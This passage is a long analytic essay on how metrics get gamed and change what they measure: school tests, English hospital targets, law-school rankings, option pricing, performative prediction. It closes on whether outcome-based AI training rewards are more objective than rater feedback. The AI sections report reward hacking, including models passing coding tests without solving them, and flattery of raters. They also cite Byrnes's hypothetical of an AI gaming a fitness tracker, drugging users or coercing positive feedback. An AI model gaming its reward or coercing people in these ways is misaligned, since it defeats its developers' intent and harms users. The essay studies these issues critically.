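Both groups of schools faced the same tests and state officials. But the schools at risk of the lowest rating were large and had many struggling pupils, so they could avoid it only by teaching a lot of those pupils more maths. The schools hoping for a high rating were smaller and had fewer pupils likely to fail. Some of them classified low-scoring pupils as needing special education, because the scores of pupils in special education did not count. In these schools, a low-scoring pupil's chance of a new special education classification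 more than doubled, from a base of 2%. Such pupils then took less demanding courses. The harm seems to have depended less on the test than on whether a school could raise its rating by some easier means than teaching.

England's hospitals are a more favourable case. The government cut the maximum wait for planned treatment from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. Managers who missed the targets risked losing their jobs, and some academics called the policy "targets and terror". Scotland had a similar health service but no such policy, so researchers could estimate the effect by subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England. OHE (2016) reports that the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 6 or 7 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. A follow-up study found no harm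 to quality of care, measured by deaths and readmissions.

*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that long waits fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, although the choice of data affected the results. The comparison matters because hospitals might have achieved the fall partly by manipulating their waiting lists. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) suggests that targets may work where people largely agree that performance has to improve. Waiting times fit this condition, since hardly anyone thinks patients should wait longer for an operation.

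Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients (later 95%) within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* summarizes research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood on how some hospitals gamed this target. These hospitals left patients waiting in queues of ambulances until managers were sure the patients could be seen in time, brought in extra staff for the period when officials measured performance, and put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

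Even so, the target seems to have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the patients it affected spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department, and that deaths fell by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital, but Gruber and colleagues compared patients with more and less severe conditions, and hospitals with more and less crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits probably explained the fall in deaths. So people may game a target, as Campbell would expect, and still produce a better result than they would have without it.

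### Exceptions and remedies

Campbell recognized exceptions, describing the census and the American cost-of-living index as "relatively immune to distortion" and recommending study of how such systems work. The census is a weak exception because, as Campbell had already explained, few people used it for political decisions. The cost-of-living index is a stronger one because the government did use it. Campbell didn't explain its resistance, but one likely reason is that the people who gain from a higher index, such as pensioners, do not collect the prices. A police department, by contrast, compiles the records that determine its own clearance rate.

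An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and a teachers' union played a similar role in a later experiment in Seattle. Campbell wanted to make such outside checks permanent. The paper also suggests using several indicators, all recognised as imperfect, but notes that the management researcher V. F. Ridgway doubted this would help. Whether it helps probably depends on the indicators chosen. An employment office that counts both interviews and placements still gives its staff no reason to help the people hardest to place. It would have to add a measure such as the share of long-term unemployed people who find work.

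Campbell also thought researchers should evaluate programmes and policies, not individual administrators or clients, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. He thought that if staff, clients or observers disagreed with the numbers, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why.

The Fordham Institute objects when opponents of school testing cite Campbell's law as a general argument against tests. Fordham favours testing, but it is right that Campbell wanted more and better evaluation. The institute also proposes making tests less predictable as the stakes rise, so that teachers cannot prepare pupils for a narrow set of familiar questions.

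Jacob and Levitt thought that schools could greatly reduce the cheating they found with inexpensive precautions like those used for college entrance exams. They were less hopeful about preventing gaming in general. Other researchers had found, for example, that schools gave pupils more calories on test days and suspended disruptive pupils during the tests.

### Whether gaming reveals a value judgment

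People can game a quantity that involves no view of what is good, so Campbell's law does not show that numbers are value-laden, although critics of metrics sometimes draw that conclusion. Soviet factories, for example, gamed the weight of a box of nails, which is as neutral as any number could be. In another case, described by the University of Bonn (2023), the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for each rat's tail they handed in. Officials may have counted every tail correctly, but rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably because people had released them to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

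A number can also depend on a value judgment and be hard to game. The cost-of-living index is an example if Julian Reiss is right that price indices assume people are better off with what they prefer. That assumption would be just as contestable if nobody had ever tried to manipulate the index. Whether a metric contains a value judgment depends on how people defined it and what they take it to show, while how easy it is to game depends on who can influence it, what they stand to gain and who is checking.

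Cheating cannot refute the weak form of the belief, which concerns only what happens when people follow the rule. Someone who thinks metrics are free of value judgment could even cite Campbell's law as support, arguing that a teacher who changes answer sheets is breaking the rule, so the remedy is to enforce it more strictly and leave less to people's discretion. This is a good reply for outright cheating, but it does not work for the nail factories. They followed their rule and reported their output correctly, so stricter enforcement would only have produced more oversized nails.

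The nail target failed because it left out the sizes people needed. While factories made a normal mix of nails, this did little harm, because a heavier total usually meant more useful nails. But the target gave managers a reason to change the mix. If a machine makes 100 nails a minute whatever their size, fifty-gram nails add 5 kilograms a minute to the total and one-gram nails add only 0.1, so a manager with a weight target has a strong reason to stop making small ones. The education researcher Daniel Koretz, whom the Fordham Institute quotes, likewise considers "incomplete measurement of desired outcomes" a primary cause of Campbell's law. For example, schools judged on reading and maths have less reason to spend time on history.

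Pressure can therefore reveal a choice that nobody noticed when they adopted the metric. It can also make earlier evidence about a proxy unreliable. A university might find that its exam results predict what former students know five years later. If it then starts paying lecturers for exam results, they may teach in ways that weaken the connection, so the university would have to check it again.

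Pressure alone cannot show that the omission matters, though. If the country had needed only large nails, the target for weight would have done no harm. An auditor can check the part of Campbell's law about corrupted records without any view of what is good, by comparing recorded burglaries with actual complaints. The part about corrupted activities is what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, because calling criminal justice or education corrupted means saying that it has become worse, which requires a view of what is good. People could disagree about whether an activity has become worse. Gruber and colleagues write that the four-hour target in emergency departments distorted medical decisions, meaning that doctors treated patients differently because of the time limit, but someone who thinks that emergency care exists mainly to save lives might see most of that change as an improvement.

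## How measures change what they measure

In Campbell's cases, someone stood to gain from a better number, but a measure can also change what it measures when nobody is trying to cheat. Mennicken and Espeland describe Mark Koester, a software developer who tracked many details of his daily life in 2017, including 2,941 km of running and about nine email checks an hour. Someone who learns that they check their email nine times an hour may start checking it less, which would lower the next year's figure. The first figure would still have been accurate, and the lower one would reflect a real change in behavior.

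When people change their behaviour because someone is observing or measuring them, social scientists call it *reactivity*. *Performativity* is the broader capacity of a measure or model to change what it describes, sometimes through software unknown to the people it affects. *Gaming* is the kind of reactivity in which people improve a number without improving what it stands for. Auditors can catch some gaming by checking records, but they would find nothing wrong with Koester's email.

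### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting it. Saying "I apologise" is itself an apology, while saying "It's raining" has no effect on the weather. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, applied the idea to economics. MacKenzie distinguishes four ways in which a theory, model or set of data can be performative:

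- *Generic performativity*: people such as traders and regulators use it.
- *Effective performativity*: their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
- *Barnesian performativity*: their use of it makes the world more like its description. The name refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied beliefs that make themselves true. A banknote, for instance, is money because people treat it as money.
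- *Counterperformativity*: their use of it makes the world less like its description.

Suppose a town publishes a list of its busiest restaurants. The list is only generically performative if people read it but eat where they would have eaten anyway, and effectively performative if it changes where they eat. It becomes more accurate if they flock to the top restaurants, and less accurate if they avoid those restaurants because of the crowds.

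Using a theory does not guarantee that it affects the outcome. Economists applied game theory to the American government's auctions of radio spectrum, but MacKenzie reads Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah as suggesting, in effect, that the results would have been much the same without it.

### Option prices

MacKenzie's main example is option pricing. A *call option* gives its holder the right to buy something at a set price on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options should cost. It works by finding a combination of shares and borrowing that pays exactly what the option would pay.

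Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. Ignoring interest, a trader can get the same result by borrowing $45 and buying half a share for $50. In a month the half share will be worth $55 or $45, which leaves $10 or nothing after the trader repays the loan. The trader put in $5, so the option should cost $5. If it sells for $7, the trader can sell the option, set up the half share and the loan, and keep $2 whatever happens. The full theory applies this reasoning to a share price that moves continuously, so the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares.

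The argument assumes that traders can borrow freely, pay no commission, and buy or sell without moving the price. These assumptions were unrealistic in 1973, when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the theory succeeded because market conditions moved closer to its assumptions and traders used it to find mispriced options, not because it had discovered an existing pattern. Each trader who sold the $7 option helped push its price towards $5. According to Brisset's summary of their paper, the theory's success lasted from 1973 to 1987.

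Not every formula could have become accurate through use. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high as the correct ones. Anyone who bought at those prices would have kept losing money, and other traders would have exploited the error, so people would soon have stopped using the formula.

Using the theory may also have made it less accurate. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Many funds had been using "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from option theory that required selling shares as prices fell. When many funds sell at once, they push prices down further, which violates the theory's assumption that trades do not move prices. Economists still disagree about how much this selling contributed to the crash. Since then, options that protect against a sharp fall have tended to cost more than the original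 model implies. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford observe that markets seldom behave exactly as even sophisticated models assume, so Barnesian performativity is at best a matter of degree.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, doubts that the theory changed as much as this account suggests. Americans were already trading options in the 1870s without such a formula. Mixon compared option prices from 1873 to 1875 with modern ones by calculating their *implied volatility*, the amount of movement in the share price that would make the formula produce the option's actual price. Seven patterns that researchers had found in modern markets also appeared in the old one, including a tendency for implied volatility to be higher than the share's actual volatility.

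The level of prices did change. For a share with an actual volatility of 30% a year, Mixon estimates that implied volatility fell from 54% in the nineteenth century to 36% on a modern exchange. If the share costs $100, the formula puts a one-month option to buy it at that price at about $3.45, ignoring interest. The option would cost about $6.20 at the nineteenth-century implied volatility and about $4.15 at the modern one, so prices are now much closer to the theory. But Mixon finds that the gap narrowed as soon as trading began on the Chicago exchange, and attributes most of the change to the exchange and a smaller part to the theory.

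MacKenzie and Millo's partial reply is that economics helped create the exchange by making options respectable again. That would show that economics had an effect, but not that using the formula made it true. The exchange and the theory arrived in the same year, so traders never had the exchange without the theory. MacKenzie accepts that comparing prices before and after cannot prove performativity. Even the price itself can be hard to determine. In one set of records, identical options on Polaroid shares sold for $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50.

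### Law-school rankings

A trader who relies on a bad formula loses money to traders with a better one, but school rankings have no equally strong check. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They published a paper in 2007 and a book, *Engines of Anxiety*, in 2016, drawing on observation and more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. They look back on the research in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). When they began, the rankings were new enough that longtime staff could describe their schools before and after. Some schools praised the project but refused to take part, so the schools they studied may not be typical.

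Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms behind the schools' reactions. One is the *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Suppose a quirk of the formula ranks two equally good schools 20th and 30th. Applicants with high test scores choose the school in 20th place, so it ends up with stronger students. Because test scores count toward the ranking, the gap between the schools grows. The magazine also asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate the schools, and someone who knew little about a school might have relied on its previous rank.

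The other mechanism is commensuration, the comparison of different things on one scale. *U.S. News* used the same formula for every law school, including those whose main aim was to train people for public service. Deans could say a lot about what made their schools special, but they found it hard to interest anyone once there was a single number to look at.

Schools changed how they used their money and staff. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), which reports on the same research, says that competition for places in the rankings encouraged schools to spend heavily on improving their numbers, whether or not this improved the education. One school can rise only if another falls, so if 200 schools each spend an extra $1 million on their rank, the average rank is still 100.5. Administrators who collected the figures told Espeland and Sauder about colleagues who had lost their jobs because the numbers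 were too low, and people who were good at managing numbers began to replace them. Candidates for dean had to explain in interviews what they would do about the school's rank or reputation.

A ranking can have these effects without anyone cheating. If a school gives its scholarships to applicants with high test scores instead of to those who need the money, the scores it reports are real, but it now does less for poorer applicants. Many deans in the study thought the ranking was a poor measure of quality but acted on it anyway, because applicants and donors did. Their early attempts to resist failed for the same reason. In 2022 Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to the magazine, which continued to rank them.

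The rankings also helped applicants by giving them clear comparisons and, as Espeland points out, some power over deans. It is harder to say how much the rankings changed what schools did. Interviews can show why administrators thought they acted as they did, but nearly all American law schools were ranked, so there was no good comparison group. Schools might have competed harder for students even without the rankings.

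Wine scores may have had a similar effect. Tasters usually score wine without food, as Nguyen notes, and a powerful wine can stand out in a long tasting even if it would overwhelm a meal. If high scores raise prices, growers have a reason to make more such wine. Critics of the American taster Robert Parker, who popularised scoring out of 100, have long complained that growers did so. Warmer summers and drinkers' own preferences may partly explain the shift.

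### Predictions that make themselves accurate

Computer scientists have expressed some of these ideas mathematically. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction helps bring about the default.

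Someone who trains a predictive model usually looks for the one with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for a model, ℓ(*Z*; θ) for its error on a case *Z*, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on its predictions. A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if

θ\* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from *D*(θ\*)

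This means that once people have acted on the model, no other model would fit the resulting data better, so a developer who retrains it on those data gets the same model.

Suppose a company forecasts attendance at village festivals, and people like to go where they expect a crowd. Average attendance is 1,000 people plus half the published forecast, or just 1,000 if the company publishes nothing.

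The company looks at past attendance and forecasts 10. Because it publishes this forecast, average attendance is 10 + 5 = 15. It retrains its model on the new figures and forecasts 15, and attendance rises to 17.5. It then forecasts 17.5, and attendance rises to 18.75. Each round halves the distance to 20, where the process settles because

20 = 10 + ½ × 20

The forecast of average attendance is now perfectly accurate, but the average would have been 10 if the company had published nothing. An auditor who only compared the forecasts with attendance might conclude that the company was just describing what people do. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that the data that result from deploying a stable model cannot refute the claim that the model is the best one.

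To measure the forecasts' effect, the auditor needs to know what would happen without them. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) notes that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case with no model, because they compare only deployed models. The company could withhold its forecasts for a random selection of festivals. This might still mislead, since those festivals could lose visitors to the ones with forecasts.

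Accuracy therefore does not show that a prediction is neutral. Shopkeepers may be glad to have 2,000 visitors instead of 1,000, but people who live next to the field may not be. An unpublished forecast of 10 would have been just as accurate as a published forecast of 20, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either result.

Pursuing accuracy can even make outcomes worse. Perdomo and colleagues define a *performatively optimal* model as the one with the smallest error on the data that its own use produces, and they use the example of a biased coin to show that it can differ from the stable model. The same mathematics can describe loans. Suppose that 70% of borrowers in one group and 30% in another would repay if predictions had no influence. Suppose also that each percentage point by which the bank's prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual repayment rate a further 0.2 points in the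 same direction. The results for the group with the lower rate are as follows.

| Model | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.183 |

The optimal model underestimates how likely these borrowers are to repay, but its average error is smaller. Its low predictions push their repayment rate further from 50%, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. A bank that cared only about reducing this error would choose the optimal model, and more of the group would default.

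These calculations do not depend on why people respond. Perdomo and colleagues treat gaming, where people change their details to get a better score, as a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that research on gaming usually starts with what people want, while performative prediction makes assumptions only about how smoothly the data change.

Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error is suitable and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If festival attendance were 10 plus 1.5 times the forecast, the forecasts would run from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and keep growing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be no single stable model when predictions have strong effects, so it studies mixtures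 of models.

### Choosing a measure and choosing an outcome

If different measures lead to different results, choosing a measure is partly choosing a result. A magazine that ranks law schools by test scores gives them a reason to compete for applicants with high scores. If it ranked them by how many graduates entered public service, they would have a reason to compete on that instead. An editor who can foresee this has to consider which kind of competition is better, as well as which formula describes the schools better.

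This argument applies even to measures with no built-in standard of goodness. Attendance at a festival is a plain count, unlike health or well-being, but publishing a forecast of it can still help some people and harm others. The argument holds only if the effects are foreseeable, however. If an editor had no idea that schools would react, the editor's choice involved no judgment about its consequences, even if they were large.

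The effects also have to be big enough to matter, and some measures have almost none. Publishing the date of a comet's return doesn't alter its orbit. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets, unlike Halley's Comet, cannot continue without people, so in one sense people always "perform" the economy. Healy doubts that this sense is very interesting, because it applies to every social practice.

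Even when people react to a forecast, they may react only a little. If average attendance were 10 plus a fiftieth of the forecast, the forecasts would settle at about 10.2, and few villagers would notice the difference. A forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether its influence is closer to a half or a fiftieth, so a critic who says that a measure has reshaped the world needs separate evidence of how large the effect is.

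*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows when it says that machine-learning systems in use are at least effectively performative. A model that reads handwritten addresses for a post office may well speed up the post, which would count as an effect in MacKenzie's sense, but it is unlikely to change anyone's handwriting. The paper is more persuasive when it objects to treating performativity as a technical problem that retraining can solve. The festival company reached a stable forecast by retraining its model, but nobody asked the villagers how many visitors they wanted.

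Sometimes the whole purpose of a measure is to change what it measures. The English government set targets for hospital waiting times because it wanted hospitals to treat patients sooner. It can defend this choice by arguing that shorter waits are worth the cost, but it can't claim that it was only recording how long people wait. Publishing nothing would also have involved a value judgment, since patients would probably have gone on waiting longer.

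## Why outcome-based AI training is presented as more objective than rater feedback

AI developers, too, choose measures to change what they measure, since training pushes a system to raise whatever number they pick as its reward. When that number comes from an outcome, such as a passed test, they often call it objective and contrast it with human raters' opinions.

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) credits most of that year's progress in language models to training on "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", such as automatic checks on maths and coding puzzles. Wu, Gao and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (2025) says that training on verifiable rewards "eliminates the subjectivity" of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues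 make "objectivity scaling" a goal for AI training because they think human raters and AI judges are both biased. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) contrasts "grounded rewards" with "human prejudgement".

Karpathy is concerned with whether a model can cheat, and Huang and colleagues with whether the checking is fair. They also accept that writing, medical consultation and policymaking often have no agreed right answer to check against. None of these writers says that choosing a reward takes no value judgment, but a claim to have eliminated subjectivity is easy to read as this strong form of the belief.

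One of the checks that Wu and colleagues describe still involves a value judgment. A model has to mark the part of an image that an object covers. The program divides the number of pixels in both the model's region and the correct region by the number in at least one of them, and gives a reward of 1 if the result is at least 0.9. Suppose the object is a tumour that covers 100 pixels of a scan. A model that misses 10 of them and adds none gets 90/100, or 0.90, and passes. A model that finds all 100 but adds 12 healthy pixels gets 100/112, or about 0.89, and fails. Everyone who runs the check will get these results, but a surgeon whose main fear is leaving cancer behind would prefer the model that failed.

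### Grounded rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, object to raters mostly because they judge an AI's actions before the consequences are known. An expert who approves a health assistant's advice before anyone follows it does not know what effect it will have. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. They would rather measure consequences, such as the user's resting heart rate, or carbon dioxide levels for a system meant to reduce global warming.

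People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert who only reads the recipe is prejudging the cake.

Silver and Sutton's proposal also deliberately includes a person's view of what is good, by letting users steer the reward. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn that goal into a reward by combining heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising on two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and the measured signals below.

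It says less about how to combine the signals. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a largely sympathetic reply, asks which observations should become rewards and which should take priority when two conflict. Suppose the user starts getting up an hour earlier to run, and so takes 6,000 more steps but sleeps an hour less. The reward goes up if it counts an hour of sleep as equal to 5,000 steps, and down if it counts the hour as equal to 8,000. A fitness tracker can record both changes but cannot determine how many steps an hour of sleep should be worth. The user's satisfaction might help, although a tired user may complain in the first week about a plan they will be glad of in a year.

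The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a harsher reply in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that a powerful AI system rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. Silver had suggested in a podcast that a system that receives people's distress signals would change course when it upset them. Byrnes answers that it could also force people to give positive feedback. He thinks adjusting the combination of signals would not help, because every available combination would reward something dangerous.

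That prediction is about future systems that can plan around their developers. Byrnes accepts that for now developers can watch what a system does, change the reward and train it again. But a developer who changes the reward because the system is doing the wrong thing relies on their own judgment of what it should do.

### The argument from absent raters

Nobody in this debate sets out a full argument that outcomes are free of value judgment, but the contrast with raters suggests one:

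1. Raters' scores express the raters' own preferences.
2. A computer can record an outcome, such as a sale or a passed test, without a rater.
3. Whatever a computer records without a person's judgment contains no value judgment.
4. So a reward based on outcomes contains no value judgment.

A metric that needs no judgment to apply can still depend on an earlier value judgment. A speed camera photographs every car that goes faster than 30 miles per hour without anyone judging the drivers, but a council chose that limit by weighing injuries against journey times. Similarly, the developer of an outcome-based reward makes a value judgment when choosing which outcome to reward, and nobody has to repeat it during training.

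*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward as only evidence of what its designer wants, so the reward can hardly be independent of what people want. Designers tend to think of particular situations and write a reward that works in those. A robot that later meets a new kind of terrain may then earn a high reward by doing something the designer never wanted.

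Testing different rewards may not settle which is best. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), trial and error can leave several reward definitions that all work technically but reflect different views of the designer's role. Suppose one traffic-light plan makes 90 drivers wait 20 seconds and 10 drivers wait two minutes, while another makes all 100 wait 40 seconds. The first plan has a shorter average wait, 30 seconds against 40, but the second has a shorter maximum wait. A developer could reward either result, and a simulation would not show which plan is fairer.

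The first two premises also need qualifying. Raters report facts as well as preferences, as when they mark an answer down for a wrong date. Some outcomes are opinions that people have expressed elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded signals include likes and exam results, but a like is a kind of rating, and somebody may have had to judge the exam essays.

Recording an outcome by computer usually involves no value judgment, but the same is true of scoring with a finished reward model. A defender who claims only this is defending the weak form of the belief.

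### What outcomes do better

Outcome-based rewards still have advantages over raters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, points out that a checking program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets developers work out what they are encouraging. A finished reward model also scores consistently, but two companies that hired different raters would build different models.

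Checks can also correct some of the raters' mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that reward models often favour long, detailed answers and overlook factual errors. They added two checks to a reward model, one for facts and one for explicit instructions such as a length limit. With the checks, the model picked the better of two answers 72.5% of the time, averaged over three sets of tests, up from 56.5% without them.

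Peng and colleagues added the three scores together, giving each a weight of 1. A true answer that breaks the length limit therefore gets 1 for facts and 0 for instructions, while a false answer that keeps to the limit gets 0 and 1. Both total 1 on these checks, so the choice between them depends on the third score, which came from raters. Someone who thinks a falsehood is worse than an extra paragraph would want different weights, and Peng and colleagues say others are free to use them.

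Outcome-based training may also remove the incentive to flatter raters. A system trained on people's approval can learn to compliment them, but compliments don't help a system scored on whether its sums are correct. The incentive to flatter remains if the outcome is likes or user satisfaction.

Silver and Sutton mainly argue that outcome-based training lets a system discover new strategies. A system trained on a rater's scores will not learn a good strategy that the rater does not appreciate. They give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step.

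Rater feedback is less limiting than it may seem, because people can often recognise a solution they could not have produced. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, notes that anyone can check a completed sudoku, and that a layperson can tell whether a website works without being able to build it. Training on outcomes also has limits, because some outcomes take a long time to measure. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test even though proposing it takes a moment.

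Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the method works for maths and code, but they report that published comparisons often give the trained model more attempts at each question than the original model. They also report that several well-known gains shrink or disappear when both models get the same number of attempts.

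Tu and colleagues also found that models trained to reason are much less likely to decline a question. In one family of models, the original left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while the version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Both were about 17% accurate on the questions they both attempted. A version trained only on worked examples left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. In another family, the trained model answered more questions than the original and was more accurate on those both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%.

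Whether a model should answer more questions depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a cautious model answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 30 right, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 40 right. With one point for each right answer, the bold model scores higher, 40 to 30. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the cautious model scores 20 and the bold one −20. A program can compute either score, but a developer who gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else has decided to treat "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer.

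### How rater feedback becomes a number

Training on human feedback also ends in a number. The formula that links raters' choices to the gap between two answers' scores is called the *Bradley–Terry model*. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap that fits best is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

When 75 out of 100 raters prefer A, the gap between the scores of A and B is ln 3, or about 1.1. Two different groups could produce that result. In one, all 100 raters are unsure, and each has a 75% chance of picking A. In the other, 75 raters always pick A because it is brief, and 25 always pick B because it is thorough. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all raters share the same preferences. It therefore treats the second group like the first, as if the 25 had made random errors. A language model trained on these scores will learn to write brief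 answers for everyone.

Adding raters reduces random error but does not resolve real disagreement. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of spotting which of two answers is correct, a majority vote of three raters will be right about 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 92%. But if 70% of people like brief answers and 30% like thorough ones, adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of that split.

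Some researchers adjust the model by giving each rater a reliability, β, which multiplies the gap between two answers' scores. When the gap is 1, a rater with a β of 2 picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This adjustment makes sense for careless raters, but a rater who consistently wants thorough answers when most want brief ones would also get a low β.

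Newer methods estimate separate preferences for individuals or groups. Somebody then has to decide whether to train for the average person, a particular group or each user separately. Liu and colleagues consider this choice the central statistical challenge. It is also a value judgment, because it determines whose preferences count.

Averaging out or discarding rater disagreement can lose information that no outcome measure contains. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated short stretches of behaviour by simulated agents. They often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned about the same reward under the task's built-in rule. The paper concludes that people's ratings capture preferences that the built-in reward does not, though some of the differences may come from carelessness.

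### Why only one of them gets called objective

Outcome-based training and rater feedback both depend on people's earlier value judgments, so something else must explain why outcome-based training is presented as more objective. Most of the several possible explanations rest on well-documented facts, but how much they influence the way people talk is a matter of interpretation.

One possible reason outcome-based training is presented as more objective is that disagreement among raters is visible in the data whenever two people choose different answers. The designers of an automatic check may have disagreed just as much, but they settled the matter before training and left behind a single rule. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) shows how well a rule hides disagreement. Five people assessed 500 AI outputs under three conditions. The table gives an example of each condition and its Fleiss' kappa, which is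 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| What the assessors had to do | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the output is good medical advice | 63.2% | 0.42 |
| Say whether it recommends only approved drugs and flags dangerous combinations or conditions | 84.7% | 0.73 |
| Run a program that checks the policy and report any violation | 98.9% | 0.98 |

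Ball concludes that many seemingly subjective properties become objective once somebody fixes the context by asking "Good according to whom, for what purpose". But fixing the context also changed the question. A hospital's list of approved drugs might leave out an expensive one that would suit a patient better. Two doctors could then agree that an answer follows the list and still disagree about whether it is good advice. In the last condition, the assessors mostly reported what a program had found, so their agreement was unsurprising.

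The experiment shows that a fixed rule produces agreement, but not that people call a reward objective because of that agreement. Wei's essay suggests that they sometimes do. Wei lists "objective truth" among the properties that make a task easy to train on, and defines it as "everyone agrees what good solutions are".

Saving labour and allowing longer training are better documented reasons for preferring outcome-based rewards. At a minute each, a million human comparisons would take almost 17,000 hours, while a program could check a million sums in seconds. A reward model saves most of that labour, but Ball cites research in which training against one for too long kept raising its scores while the real quality of the answers fell. Karpathy says that objective rewards allow much longer training, and puts "non-gameable" in brackets after "objective" as if to explain it. By "objective" he may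 simply mean that the reward still works after a great deal of training.

"Non-gameable" is too strong, because models sometimes pass coding tests without solving the problem. Karpathy's review also describes a loss of trust in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so companies can train their models on very similar tasks.

The vocabulary may also mislead. Verifiable rewards were nearly named after "ground truth", which remains the common term for the answers that a program checks against. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that works with images and text, separates tasks with "objective correctness" from tasks that need human preferences. Yet it also says that its checking method copes well with "noisy or imperfect ground truth". The imperfection must lie in the reference answer, since a truth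 cannot be imperfect. For example, if the task is to find the dog in a photograph, the reference may be a box drawn by somebody who had to decide whether to include the lead. Specialists presumably know this, and there seems to be no study of whether the phrase misleads anyone else.

Another influence may be a lesson that many AI researchers draw from their field's history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) applies this lesson to rewards, warning that the rewards developers often add for intermediate steps build in people's ideas about how to do a task instead of encouraging the intended result. That is a good reason to reward results, but it concerns methods, not goals. A chess program may find better moves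 than any person would, but people decided that it should try to win. The same paper cites studies in which even experienced practitioners had trouble designing rewards, which suggests that the right reward is not simply there to be found.

The most speculative explanation is that talking about outcomes shifts responsibility away from the developer. Silver and Sutton write that grounded rewards "arise from the environment itself". If a company trains a system on likes and it learns to promote angry posts, the company can say that the system learned from what users did, much as Porter's officials could point to a rule. But the company chose to count users' likes rather than their complaints, blocked accounts or hours of lost sleep. There is no evidence that any of these writers chose their words to avoid blame, and Silver and Sutton give users a say in the reward.

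## The judgments inside rewards for mathematics and code

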